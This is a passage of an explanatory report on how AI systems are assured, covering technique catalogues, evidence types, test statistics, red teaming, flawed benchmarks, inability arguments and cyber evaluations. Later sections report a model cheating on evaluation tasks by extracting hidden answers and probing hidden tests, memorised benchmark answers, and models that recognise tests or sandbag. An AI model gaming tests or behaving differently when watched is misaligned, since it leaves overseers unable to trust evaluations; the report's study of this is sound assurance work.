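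Medical devices have their own standards, but the classes are still useful for thinking about the sepsis tool. A version that adds up points for five vital signs might belong in Class I, while one that runs on a general-purpose language model might belong in Class III. From a Class III result, the hospital would learn that it has no accepted set of methods to choose from. A database organised by goal rarely reveals this gap, because a search for "safety" nearly always returns something. The draft TS 22440 series is meant to extend this work with requirements, guidance and examples of application.

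### By assurance goal

The Alan Turing Institute developed the TEA Techniques database as an extension of its TEA platform, on which project teams draw assurance cases. The database is meant to help teams find evidence for those cases. Teams can also share their cases publicly for others to learn from, according to the Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*.

The database has grown quickly. An early description of the project on Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists 92 techniques under six goals: explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety and transparency. By March 2026, the Alan Turing Institute's *Knowledge Graph* listed 121 techniques, 8 goals, 171 tags and 464 resources (papers, software and documentation). A sample conversation in the Institute's *MCP Server*, a guide to searching the database with an AI assistant, gives the same number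 of techniques but 7 goals, 194 tags and 456 resources. Security is one of the added goals, and the eighth may be the "General" category in the site's menu.

**What gets in.** The Alan Turing Institute's *Technique Evaluation* uses "technique" broadly, for algorithms and statistical tests, documentation standards and organisational processes such as red teaming. The maintainers consider six criteria before they add a technique:

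1. Relevance: does it directly address an assurance goal, and could its output be credible evidence for specific claims?
2. Evidence: what kind of output does it produce, and how would that output support an argument?
3. Scope: which models, data and life-cycle stages does it suit, and does it explain single predictions or the whole model?
4. Maturity: is it established or peer-reviewed, is there evidence that it works, and do people understand its assumptions?
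5. Practicality: how much expertise, computing power and data does it need?
6. Usability: can developers, auditors and regulators understand the output, and are its limits documented?

These questions are sensible, and the first two are close to Hawkins and Kelly's. But the maintainers have to answer them without knowing which claim a user will make. They can decide that a technique could support some claim about fairness, but the hospital still has to find out whether it supports the patient-group claim. The criteria also have no pass mark, so a technique with little evidence of validity could be accepted because it is relevant and easy to use. Anyone can propose an entry through the software site GitHub. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Community Contributions*, review and any amendments typically take two to four weeks.

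Each entry carries tags that help readers find a technique. The Alan Turing Institute's *Tag Definitions* sorts these tags into eight main categories: assurance goal, applicable models, life-cycle stage, expertise needed, type of evidence, type of data, data requirements and type of technique. Two more categories, which apply only to some entries, record whether an explanation concerns a single prediction or the whole model, and the approach to fairness. Tags can have several levels. For example, explainability has a branch for feature analysis, which includes a branch for methods that attribute importance to features.

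Users who do not want to browse can answer questions in the Alan Turing Institute's *Interactive Technique Finder*, starting from a goal, a type of model or a type of technique. At each question, the finder shows how many techniques fit each answer and hides answers that fit none. At the end, it lists techniques with a match score, such as "100% match", and the reasons for the match.

The score measures how well a technique's tags match the user's answers, so a technique can score perfectly and still provide no useful evidence about the claim. Suppose the hospital searches for fairness techniques that produce quantitative metrics. In the Institute's example of this search, the results include demographic parity, which compares how often the tool raises an alert in each group, and equalised odds, which compares the groups' miss rates and false alarm rates.

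Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and 100 patients in the first and 20 in the second have sepsis. A tool that alerts staff to exactly those patients raises alerts for 10% of the first group and 2% of the second. It fails demographic parity, but the patient-group claim is true because the tool misses nobody. A tool that misses 20% of cases in both groups and has equal false-alarm rates satisfies equalised odds, but the claim is false because the miss rates exceed the hospital's 10% threshold. To check the claim, the hospital needs to compare each group's miss rate with that threshold. It would already compute those rates when testing for equalised odds.

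Filters also narrow the search less than they appear to. The Alan Turing Institute's *Categories*, apparently from an earlier stage of the project, lists 53 techniques under fairness, 52 each under reliability and transparency, 39 under explainability, 19 under safety, 7 under privacy and 3 under security. These add up to 225, so even if the catalogue already had 121 techniques, they would average almost two goals each. Filtering by type of evidence can narrow the search even less. In the sample conversation with an AI assistant, the assistant says that 98 fairness techniques produce quantitative metrics, but later says that only 61 techniques address fairness. The 98 are probably spread over the whole catalogue, because the function that the assistant used to count types of evidence can't filter by goal, unlike the main search function. If so, asking for a quantitative metric eliminates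 only 23 of the 121 techniques.

One search function comes closer to what the writer of an assurance case needs by letting them enter a claim, such as "the model treats all groups fairly", along with the type of model, the type of data and the life-cycle stage. The software then suggests techniques whose entries resemble the claim, using semantic search, which converts text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

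This is useful for listing candidates. For the override claim, it would probably favour entries that mention human oversight or explanations for users. But an entry can resemble a claim and still describe a technique that wouldn't show whether the claim is true. An entry on staff questionnaires might be close to the claim in wording even if staff who miss most wrong alerts would answer just as confidently as staff who catch them. The software also works out the match anew for each query, without giving a written reason that a reviewer could examine.

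### The record for SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a model's prediction by scoring how much each input raised or lowered it relative to the model's average prediction. If the sepsis tool's average risk estimate is 5% and it gives one patient 35%, SHAP might split the 30-point difference into 20 points for a high blood lactate level, 12 for a fast heart rate and −2 for the patient's age.

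The Alan Turing Institute's *SHapley Additive exPlanations* has the same parts as other entries. After a description come three example uses, one for each goal:

| Goal | Example use in the record | A possible claim about the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Find out why a model flagged a valuable customer as likely to leave | Staff can find out which inputs led to an alert |
| Fairness | Compare SHAP values across groups of loan applicants to see whether race or gender has undue influence | A patient's sex does not unduly influence the risk estimate |
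| Reliability | Check that a diagnostic model relies on clinical inputs rather than, say, the time of an appointment | The tool does not rely on the hour at which a nurse took the blood |

The examples in the record suggest the claims in the last column but don't state them, so the hospital would have to write them and judge whether SHAP's output could support them. These claims also differ from the ones the hospital set out to defend. If the tool has no input for whether a patient takes immune-suppressing drugs, SHAP cannot assign that fact a score. The tool could still miss 20% of sepsis cases among those patients, perhaps because the drugs mask fever. SHAP appears under fairness, but for the patient-group claim it would fail Hawkins and Kelly's first question, which is whether this type of evidence can support the claim at all.

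The record then lists four limitations. SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent, so it can mislead when they are correlated, as heart rate and temperature are in a feverish patient. The number of predictions it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and 20 inputs have about a million possible combinations. Results also depend on the background data that SHAP uses as a baseline, so the same alert could have one explanation relative to all inpatients and another relative to patients in intensive care. Finally, averages over many predictions can hide inputs that matter only in a subgroup.

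These warnings are useful, but the record lists them for the technique as a whole, not for each example. The warning about averages matters a lot for a claim about patient groups but hardly at all for the explanation of one alert. The resources include two software packages, two tutorials and a research paper on how the size of the background data affects the stability of the results. A hospital could use these to learn how to run SHAP, but it would need clinical knowledge to decide which warnings threaten its claim.

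The machine-readable version of the record, a knowledge graph, has the same structure. It can link a technique to the goals it addresses, tags, related techniques and resources. SHAP, for example, is linked to explainability, fairness and reliability, to tags such as "model-agnostic", to related methods and to a reference. Claims are not among the graph's four types of entity, so software can follow a link from SHAP to fairness but not to a statement about a system that could be true or false.

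This choice is understandable, since no catalogue could list in advance every claim that every hospital might make. The missing link would naturally go in the TEA platform, where the claims are. The early description of TEA Techniques calls it a "core plugin" for the platform, but in March 2026 the Alan Turing Institute's *Project Information* still marked the integration "Coming Soon". In April, the institute's *Plugin Ecosystem* stated that developers would build the plugin system after the core platform reached a stable version 1.0. The institute's *Changelog* had listed version 0.2.0 in January without a release date. So as of spring 2026, a team could consult the database, including through an AI assistant, but had to copy what it found into the assurance case by hand.

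### By life-cycle objective

York's Body of Knowledge is organised by the objectives a team has to meet to assure a system, from defining the required behaviour to gaining approval for operation. Ward's *Interpretability techniques* covers one of these objectives, making a machine-learning system understandable enough to assure. A technique such as SHAP would be relevant here, but Ward has the team make several decisions before choosing one. The team first decides who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand and when. It writes these needs down as requirements, then decides what type of interpretability would meet them.

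The main types are transparent and explainable models. A transparent model is simple enough for people to follow how it works. An explainable model may be too complex for that, but an additional method helps people understand why it makes its predictions. A local method explains one decision, while a global method approximates the whole model with a simpler one.

For example, the hospital might require that investigators can identify the cause after the tool misses a case, which calls for a local explanation of the estimate for one patient. If it instead required doctors to predict which patients the tool will miss, an explanation of one past case would help little. Ward distinguishes these uses as understanding a system retrospectively and prospectively. The hospital would have to choose between them before opening a list of techniques, whereas in TEA Techniques it could select "explainability"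 without deciding.

After implementing a technique, the team gives its audience the explanations in a suitable format and then evaluates them. Ward's two criteria are whether the explanations suit the audience and whether they are faithful to what the system does. An explanation can meet one criterion and fail the other. A ward doctor may find a short sentence about lactate clear even if lactate had little effect on the estimate, and a faithful plot of 40 inputs may be useless during a night shift.

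Ward notes that the process may end with the team choosing a transparent model, so the hospital might decide to buy a simpler tool instead of an explanation method for the one it has. TEA Techniques also includes simpler models, such as generalised additive models, and lists them with SHAP under feature analysis. The hospital can run SHAP on a finished tool, but it would have to replace the tool to adopt a generalised additive model. Starting from requirements makes that difference clear early, but it requires more work before the search begins. Ward's guidance also covers only interpretability, so the hospital would need other entries for the miss-rate claim.

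The life-cycle stage is a much weaker guide to choosing a technique than the objective. DSIT's portfolio includes a table that marks which of eight types of technique, plus "other ongoing testing", a team can use at each of seven stages. At the scoping stage it marks only impact assessment, compliance audit and other ongoing testing, but for live operation it marks everything, so it doesn't help a hospital that already uses the sepsis tool decide where to start. The table first marks bias audits at the development stage, although DSIT's definition includes looking for unfair bias in the input data. A hospital that relied on the table could miss the chance to check, while the vendor is still collecting training records, whether they include enough patients from each group.

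### By type of evidence

Nair and colleagues reviewed how people provide evidence in safety certification. They selected 218 peer-reviewed studies, from fields including aviation, rail and cars, out of almost 5,000 published between 1990 and 2012. They used these to build a hierarchy with 49 basic types of evidence, which they believed was the most comprehensive classification at the time. It covers information about the people and processes behind a system as well as the system itself. They give test results, system specifications and the competence of personnel as general examples of evidence.

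This classification starts from the artefact, so it is particularly useful for finding gaps. The hospital could go through the types and notice that it has test results but no record of who judged which patients had sepsis, or whether they were qualified. It would be harder to use the hierarchy to choose a method, because a record review and a silent run on the wards both produce test results, and the label does not show which is stronger evidence. Nair and colleagues were studying evidence of compliance with standards, so an artefact could appear in the hierarchy because certifiers commonly accept it. They found that most published approaches to structuring and assessing evidence had not been validated in realistic settings.

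Lee and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, classify evidence for AI in particular. Their seven families are too broad to settle the choice of a technique, but Lee and colleagues also classify the other parts of the case. They distinguish three types of claim (assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based) and five types of argument:

- Demonstrative
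- Comparative
- Causal or explanatory
- Risk-based
- Normative

Lee and colleagues connect these with forms of reasoning, such as deduction, statistical inference and analogy. They intend the categories as different ways of looking at a case, so the categories can overlap.

Classifying the argument helps a team work out what evidence it needs. If clinicians disagree so often about sepsis that the hospital cannot establish a reliable miss rate, it might instead claim that the tool misses no more cases than the paper chart that nurses use now. Lee and colleagues note that AI evaluators often infer safety from such comparisons when they lack a stable right answer. Having classified its argument as a comparison, the hospital would know that it needs results for both the tool and the chart on the same patients. The same clinicians would have to judge both, so that errors in their diagnoses would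 affect the two in a similar way. The hospital would also have to defend the chart as a standard, because a tool that is no worse than a bad chart could still be unsafe.

A classification of evidence is therefore more useful for choosing techniques when it includes claims and arguments, but it still does not name the technique. The hospital would have to judge whether running the comparison on old records or during live shifts would better reveal a difference. Lee and colleagues also propose a registry of verified safety cases that oversight organisations could use to compare systems. If teams could consult it too, they could see what evidence others had used for similar claims.

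### By tool or case study

The OECD's catalogue is much broader than the others. It uses "tool" for almost anything that helps to make AI more trustworthy, from software to staff workshops and guidelines. Technical tools include software for detecting bias and testing robustness, procedural tools include risk-management frameworks, and educational tools include training programmes. Separate sections cover metrics and use cases, which are people's accounts of their experience with a tool. Someone who knows what kind of tool they want can find one quickly by filtering by the OECD's principles for AI, purpose, life-cycle stage or intended user.

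Many entries in the OECD catalogue do not produce evidence. A workshop on responsible AI might improve how the hospital buys software, but the attendance list would support only a claim about who attended. Other entries help organise evidence. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, for example, describes the TEA platform, which helps a team write an assurance case but does not test anything. The hospital would have to pick out the entries that produce evidence about the sepsis tool.

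Organisations and individuals can submit tools, including tools they did not make, and OECD staff check the submissions for accuracy and objectivity. Software also collects projects from GitHub that are popular among developers, measured by how often people copy or star them. The OECD gives the cut-off as the top 10% in one place and the top 1% in another. ChatGPT fills in some of the categories for these projects, such as which principle a tool serves, and the OECD reviews the results. The OECD also removes entries that nobody has updated for two years. These steps help keep a large collection current, but a tool's popularity among developers does not establish its validity as evidence, and the OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools themselves.

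DSIT's portfolio, first published in June 2023, collects case studies of assurance in practice. Users can search by sector and type of technique. The eight types are impact assessment, impact evaluation, bias audit, compliance audit, certification, conformity assessment, performance testing and formal verification. DSIT also links each case study to the five principles in the government's AI regulation white paper, which include fairness and "safety, security and robustness". Whittaker's *AI assurance techniques*, a law firm's note on an updated edition, counted 72 use cases.

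The TEA platform also appears in this collection, in a case study titled *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*. The OECD's entry describes a product that a team could adopt, while a DSIT case study is meant to describe a real use of assurance. A case study can include practical details that a general description leaves out, such as how an organisation combined several methods or who had to take part. For the override claim, a hospital might learn more from another hospital's account of a simulated shift than from a general entry on user testing.

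It would still have to ask how similar the other hospital was, as it does with the vendor's test sites. DSIT intends its portfolio to show the range of options and does not endorse the techniques or organisations in it. Organisations submit the case studies themselves, and a company whose bias audit missed a serious problem has little reason to submit one.

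## What can tests, benchmarks and red teaming show?

Tests, benchmarks and red teaming all involve running a system, or letting people use it, and recording what happens. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the record directly supports only a measured claim, and a useful claim about how the system will behave in use needs a further assumption. The table gives both claims and the assumption for five families of technique. The last three rows are for cases where nothing bad happened, because safety cases mostly rely on such results.

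| Technique | What the result directly supports | What people want to conclude | Assumption in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The system failed k times in these n cases | Its failure rate in use is below some bound | The cases are independent, and the testers drew them as they occur in use |
| Benchmark | The model got this share of these items right under this scoring method | The model has the skill | The items are sound, new to the model and typical of the skill |
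| Red teaming | This team did not break the system in the time it had | Attackers will not break it | Attackers are no more able, better equipped or more persistent |
| Capability evaluation | The model failed these tasks with these tools and this budget | The model cannot cause the harm | The harm requires these abilities, and the testers drew out everything the model can do |
| Human trial | These people did no better with the model than without it | The model does not help people cause harm | The people, tasks and model resemble those of concern, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference |

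### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and testers try it on n cases that they draw independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.99%. Lowering the bound to one failure in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 clean trials.

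If a system failed in 1% of uses or more, testers would see 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time. 300 clean trials therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The confidence level describes the test procedure. The probability that the claim is true may not be 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the system before the test.

A claim that covers several conditions needs enough trials in each one. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, uses the rule of three to plan its runs. It needs a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions to support a claim that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time.

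In the earlier example, the sepsis tool caught all 20 cases in a short silent run. This gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its miss rate, which is too high for the miss-rate claim. Catching 29 out of 29 would be enough. Only patients with sepsis count towards the 29, so if 2% of patients develop it, the hospital would need to follow about 1,450 patients. The patient-group claim needs 29 cases in every group.

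A zero-failure test would be a poor choice here anyway. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% satisfies the claim, but it would fail the test about 77% of the time by missing at least one of the 29 cases. The hospital would do better to test 200 cases and accept up to 12 misses, which still puts the bound below 10%. The same tool would pass that test about 80% of the time. Zero-failure tests suit failures that a good system would hardly ever have.

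Developers can also game zero-failure tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the method as well established, typically in mechanical and electrical engineering, and raises the possibility that developers have already calibrated their systems to pass. A sepsis tool that raised an alert for every patient would miss no cases, so it would pass any number of trials. A hospital therefore has to limit false alarms in the same test.

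The bound applies to real use only if the test cases resemble it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each case must be as probable in the test as in operation. Engineers call the distribution of cases in operation the operational profile. A silent run on consecutive patients nearly meets this condition, though a run in July would include few of winter's chest infections. The trials must also be independent, a condition that is easier to violate by accident. For example, 300 hourly readings from ten patients are not 300 independent trials, because a patient whose sepsis the tool misses at noon will probably look much the same at one o'clock. For a general-purpose model, even the operational profile is guesswork, because users keep finding new uses for the model.

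### Why 300 failed attacks are different

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get harmful output from a chatbot and every one fails. The same formula can't show that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. Red teamers choose each attempt in light of the last rather than drawing attempts from a population, so there is no rate for the formula to bound. If all 300 are variations on one trick that the developer has already blocked, they amount to something closer to a single trial. If the team is ingenious, the attempts may be much harsher than anything ordinary users would do.

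Real attackers also search for weaknesses rather than drawing prompts at random, and once someone finds a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it. A weakness that ordinary users would hit once in ten million conversations can then cause harm every day. A developer could bound the share of attacking teams that would succeed by drawing whole teams at random from the population of likely attackers. If 30 such teams all failed, the developer could be 95% confident that at most about 10% of teams in that population would succeed. But no developer has a list of likely attackers to draw from, and even one successful team in a hundred might be too many.

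Red teaming is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. One successful attack establishes that the system can fail in that way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. A break-in proves that the vault has a weakness, while a vault that stays locked is some evidence that the defences work. But the bank has to decide which kind of thief to test against, because a team with lockpicks and rope won't find out whether a stranger could talk an employee into opening the door.

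This description of the system, the attacker and the harm is called a threat model, and it limits which claims a red-team result can support. Software tools also have threat models. CSET surveyed 23 resources for red teaming and related evaluation, 18 of which could run tests directly. Some, such as Nvidia's Garak, run a fixed set of attacks. Garak focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker words or formats a request so that the model ignores its earlier instructions. If such a tool finds no problems, that is little evidence about whether an AI assistant might destroy a company's files with no attacker involved.

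*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, lists flexibility as a main advantage of red teaming, since testers can change their prompts as they find weak points. The same flexibility makes exercises hard to compare. Ofcom also notes that UK law prevents firms from testing directly whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material, because making or possessing it is a crime. A safety case covering that harm therefore needs other evidence.

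Companies often summarise red teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rates often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. The rate can change greatly depending on what counts as an attack. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and testers try each prompt 50 times. The success rate is 2% if they count every attempt, but about 64% if they count prompts that worked at least once. If two companies had identical models, the one that used the first count could look far safer than the one that used the second.

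Evaluators also need a way to decide which outputs are harmful. More than half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey use another AI model to do this, and none explicitly supports human scoring. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI scores are. If a scorer misses one in five harmful answers, a true attack success rate of 10% appears as 8%. The more serious problem for a safety case is that a log with no recorded failures may still contain several harmful answers.

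### Benchmarks with faulty items

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because every model is tested on the same items, but the results depend on the quality of those items. Two corrections in 2026 found serious faults in benchmarks that experts had already checked.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Its solution counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI selected the problems from a larger benchmark in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of that benchmark's problems, with three engineers assigned to each.

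OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed.
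- In 18.8%, the tests checked for more than the description requested. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three that the original programmers had fixed together.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked from those a model had struggled with. The audit found 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, since nobody audited the rest. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

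Some models had apparently memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included information from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks.

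Tests that reject correct work lower a model's score, and remembered answers raise it. Which fault threatens an assurance case depends on the claim. If a hospital claims that a coding model is good enough to maintain its software, remembered answers are the problem because they can make the model look more capable than it is, while rejected correct solutions make the evidence conservative. If a developer claims that a model is too weak to write dangerous software, rejected correct solutions are the problem because the model may be stronger than its score suggests. A benchmark can have both faults, as this one did, and they may not cancel out.

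Changing to a newer benchmark may not help. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. NeuronFeed, a website that summarises technology news, reports that OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

The second correction was to FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, keeps most of them private. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June that addressed errors in a larger share, 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

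Keeping problems private protects them from contamination, but also means fewer outsiders can find mistakes. Mistakes are even harder to find when the problems are very hard, because most people will assume the model is wrong when its answer differs from the official one, and few can check. Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after the update, so a case that cites a score from before June needs a new score for comparison with current results.

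### From low scores to an inability argument

Benchmarks of dangerous skills have a special role in safety cases, because a developer may hope for a low score. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes it, an inability argument claims that a system is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such an argument for cyberattacks, in the claims, arguments and evidence notation. The developer proceeds from the top down:

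1. It claims that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides this into a claim about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks.
2. For conventional attacks, it lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is that the model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
3. It chooses proxy tasks, which are tasks it can test whose results should predict the ability in the risk model. The usual ones are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.
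4. It sets a threshold by estimating how people at different levels would score. In the example, the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", a more capable attacker.
5. It tests the model, alone or with people, and shows that the results stay below the threshold.

The low score then supports the claims above it in reverse order: the model cannot do the proxy tasks, so it cannot give the non-expert the help described in the risk model, and therefore this route to harm is closed.

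Developers cannot test every risk model, so Goemans and colleagues ask them to test at least the easiest ones. If an AI model cannot help with a simple attack, it probably cannot help with a sophisticated one. This inference would be fairly safe for people but is less safe for AI models, which AISI has noted struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but have no trouble with others that people find hard.

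The choice of tasks creates another weakness, which Goemans and colleagues record as a defeater. Evaluators who want to deploy a model have a reason to choose tasks it does badly. Outside reviewers could check the selection, but a developer may also leave out a risk model it has never heard of, because some attack methods are secret for national security reasons.

The claim about novel attacks rests on different evidence, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The developer instead offers plans to monitor for new attacks, revise the case if it finds any, and take the system offline in an emergency. These plans show that the developer would respond, but not what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues add that harm might occur faster than anyone could react, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

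Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. A low score may mean only that the testers used poor prompts or too few tools. Where the threat is a well-resourced attacker, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to try better prompts, software tools and extra training until further effort brings little improvement. A foreign government might still have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. One remedy is to set the threshold well below the level at which the model would become dangerous, so that the model could improve somewhat without invalidating the claim.

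The argument holds only if all of these steps do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Bloomfield and Rushby's calculations to a fragment of the template with only seven components. Reaching 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim required 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent and the claim fails if any one of them does. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim might not need such high confidence in each component.

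### How later models overtook the claims

When Goemans and colleagues published the template in November 2024, they wrote that developers mostly relied on inability arguments, stated or unstated. By the spring of 2026, such arguments were becoming difficult to make for cyberattacks. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. A developer could hardly claim that a model with such results is below apprentice level.

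AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first.

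The second result was out of date a month later. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described tests of a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A safety case based on the April failure would have become invalid even though the model's name had not changed.

A test result also depends on how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the model may use. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On the ranges it allowed 100 million and expected that models would do better still with more. An attacker with money could supply more, so a model's failure within the limit doesn't show that it would fail with a higher one.

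The ranges have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off an alarm, so passing these tests doesn't show that a model could attack every network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but that these results don't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The ranges lack defences, and a model that cannot get through an undefended network will probably not get through a defended one, so failure on a range supports an inability argument. Once a model succeeds, the range no longer supports that argument, and AISI says that such environments will stop distinguishing between the strongest models. AISI's shorter tasks have nearly reached this point, since the newest models complete almost all of the long ones, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours.

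A developer in this position can build harder tests and make a narrower claim, for instance that the model cannot attack a well-defended bank. It can also switch to one of two other arguments that Goemans and colleagues name, both of which need tests of something other than the model's skill. The developer can argue for control, meaning that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, or for trustworthiness, meaning that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm.

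### One set of runs, three results

After running the tasks, testers still have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

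| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The figure is that high because discarding runs left no data for several of the long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

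How to score runs in which the model cheated depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether the model can do honest software work should count them as failures. For a claim that the model is incapable of something dangerous, the same rule could favour the developer by understating what the model can do. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly, and breaking into the test's hidden files is itself a dangerous skill. Counting those runs as successes would also be wrong, because finding an answer key doesn't show that the model can do 270 hours of engineering.

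METR judged that the model was not far beyond existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion about risk on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. A safety case that cited the 11.3-hour figure as the reason would therefore misrepresent METR's argument.

### If the model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide a skill. Goemans and colleagues call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and considered it very unlikely in the models of 2024.

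Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks. If it recognised none of 300 realistic trials as tests, its chance of getting through them all without misbehaving would be about one in five million. If it recognised 90% of the trials and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 0.5% of trials overall, and its chance of passing them all would rise to 22%. If it recognised every trial, it would be certain to pass. A clean result therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety as recognition increases, because a bad model becomes almost as likely to pass as a good one (the likelihood ratio approaches 1).

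Running more trials does not solve the problem of a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. The zero-failure bound would keep falling, but it would apply only to misbehaviour in tests. Testers can make trials more realistic, or examine records of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. To reveal hidden skills, Goemans and colleagues favour training the model on examples of the task done well, arguing that it would be hard for a model to keep underperforming through such training. They acknowledge that this can fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model.

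A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it, but evaluators lose the usual reason for assuming that its behaviour in the test is typical. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR believes that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model behaves well or only hides its misbehaviour. Tests before deployment do not normally provide that access.

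### Trials with people

Many claims about harm concern people who use a model, so some evaluators test those users. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience took part in a trial and were assigned at random to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 people could use only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA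 and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

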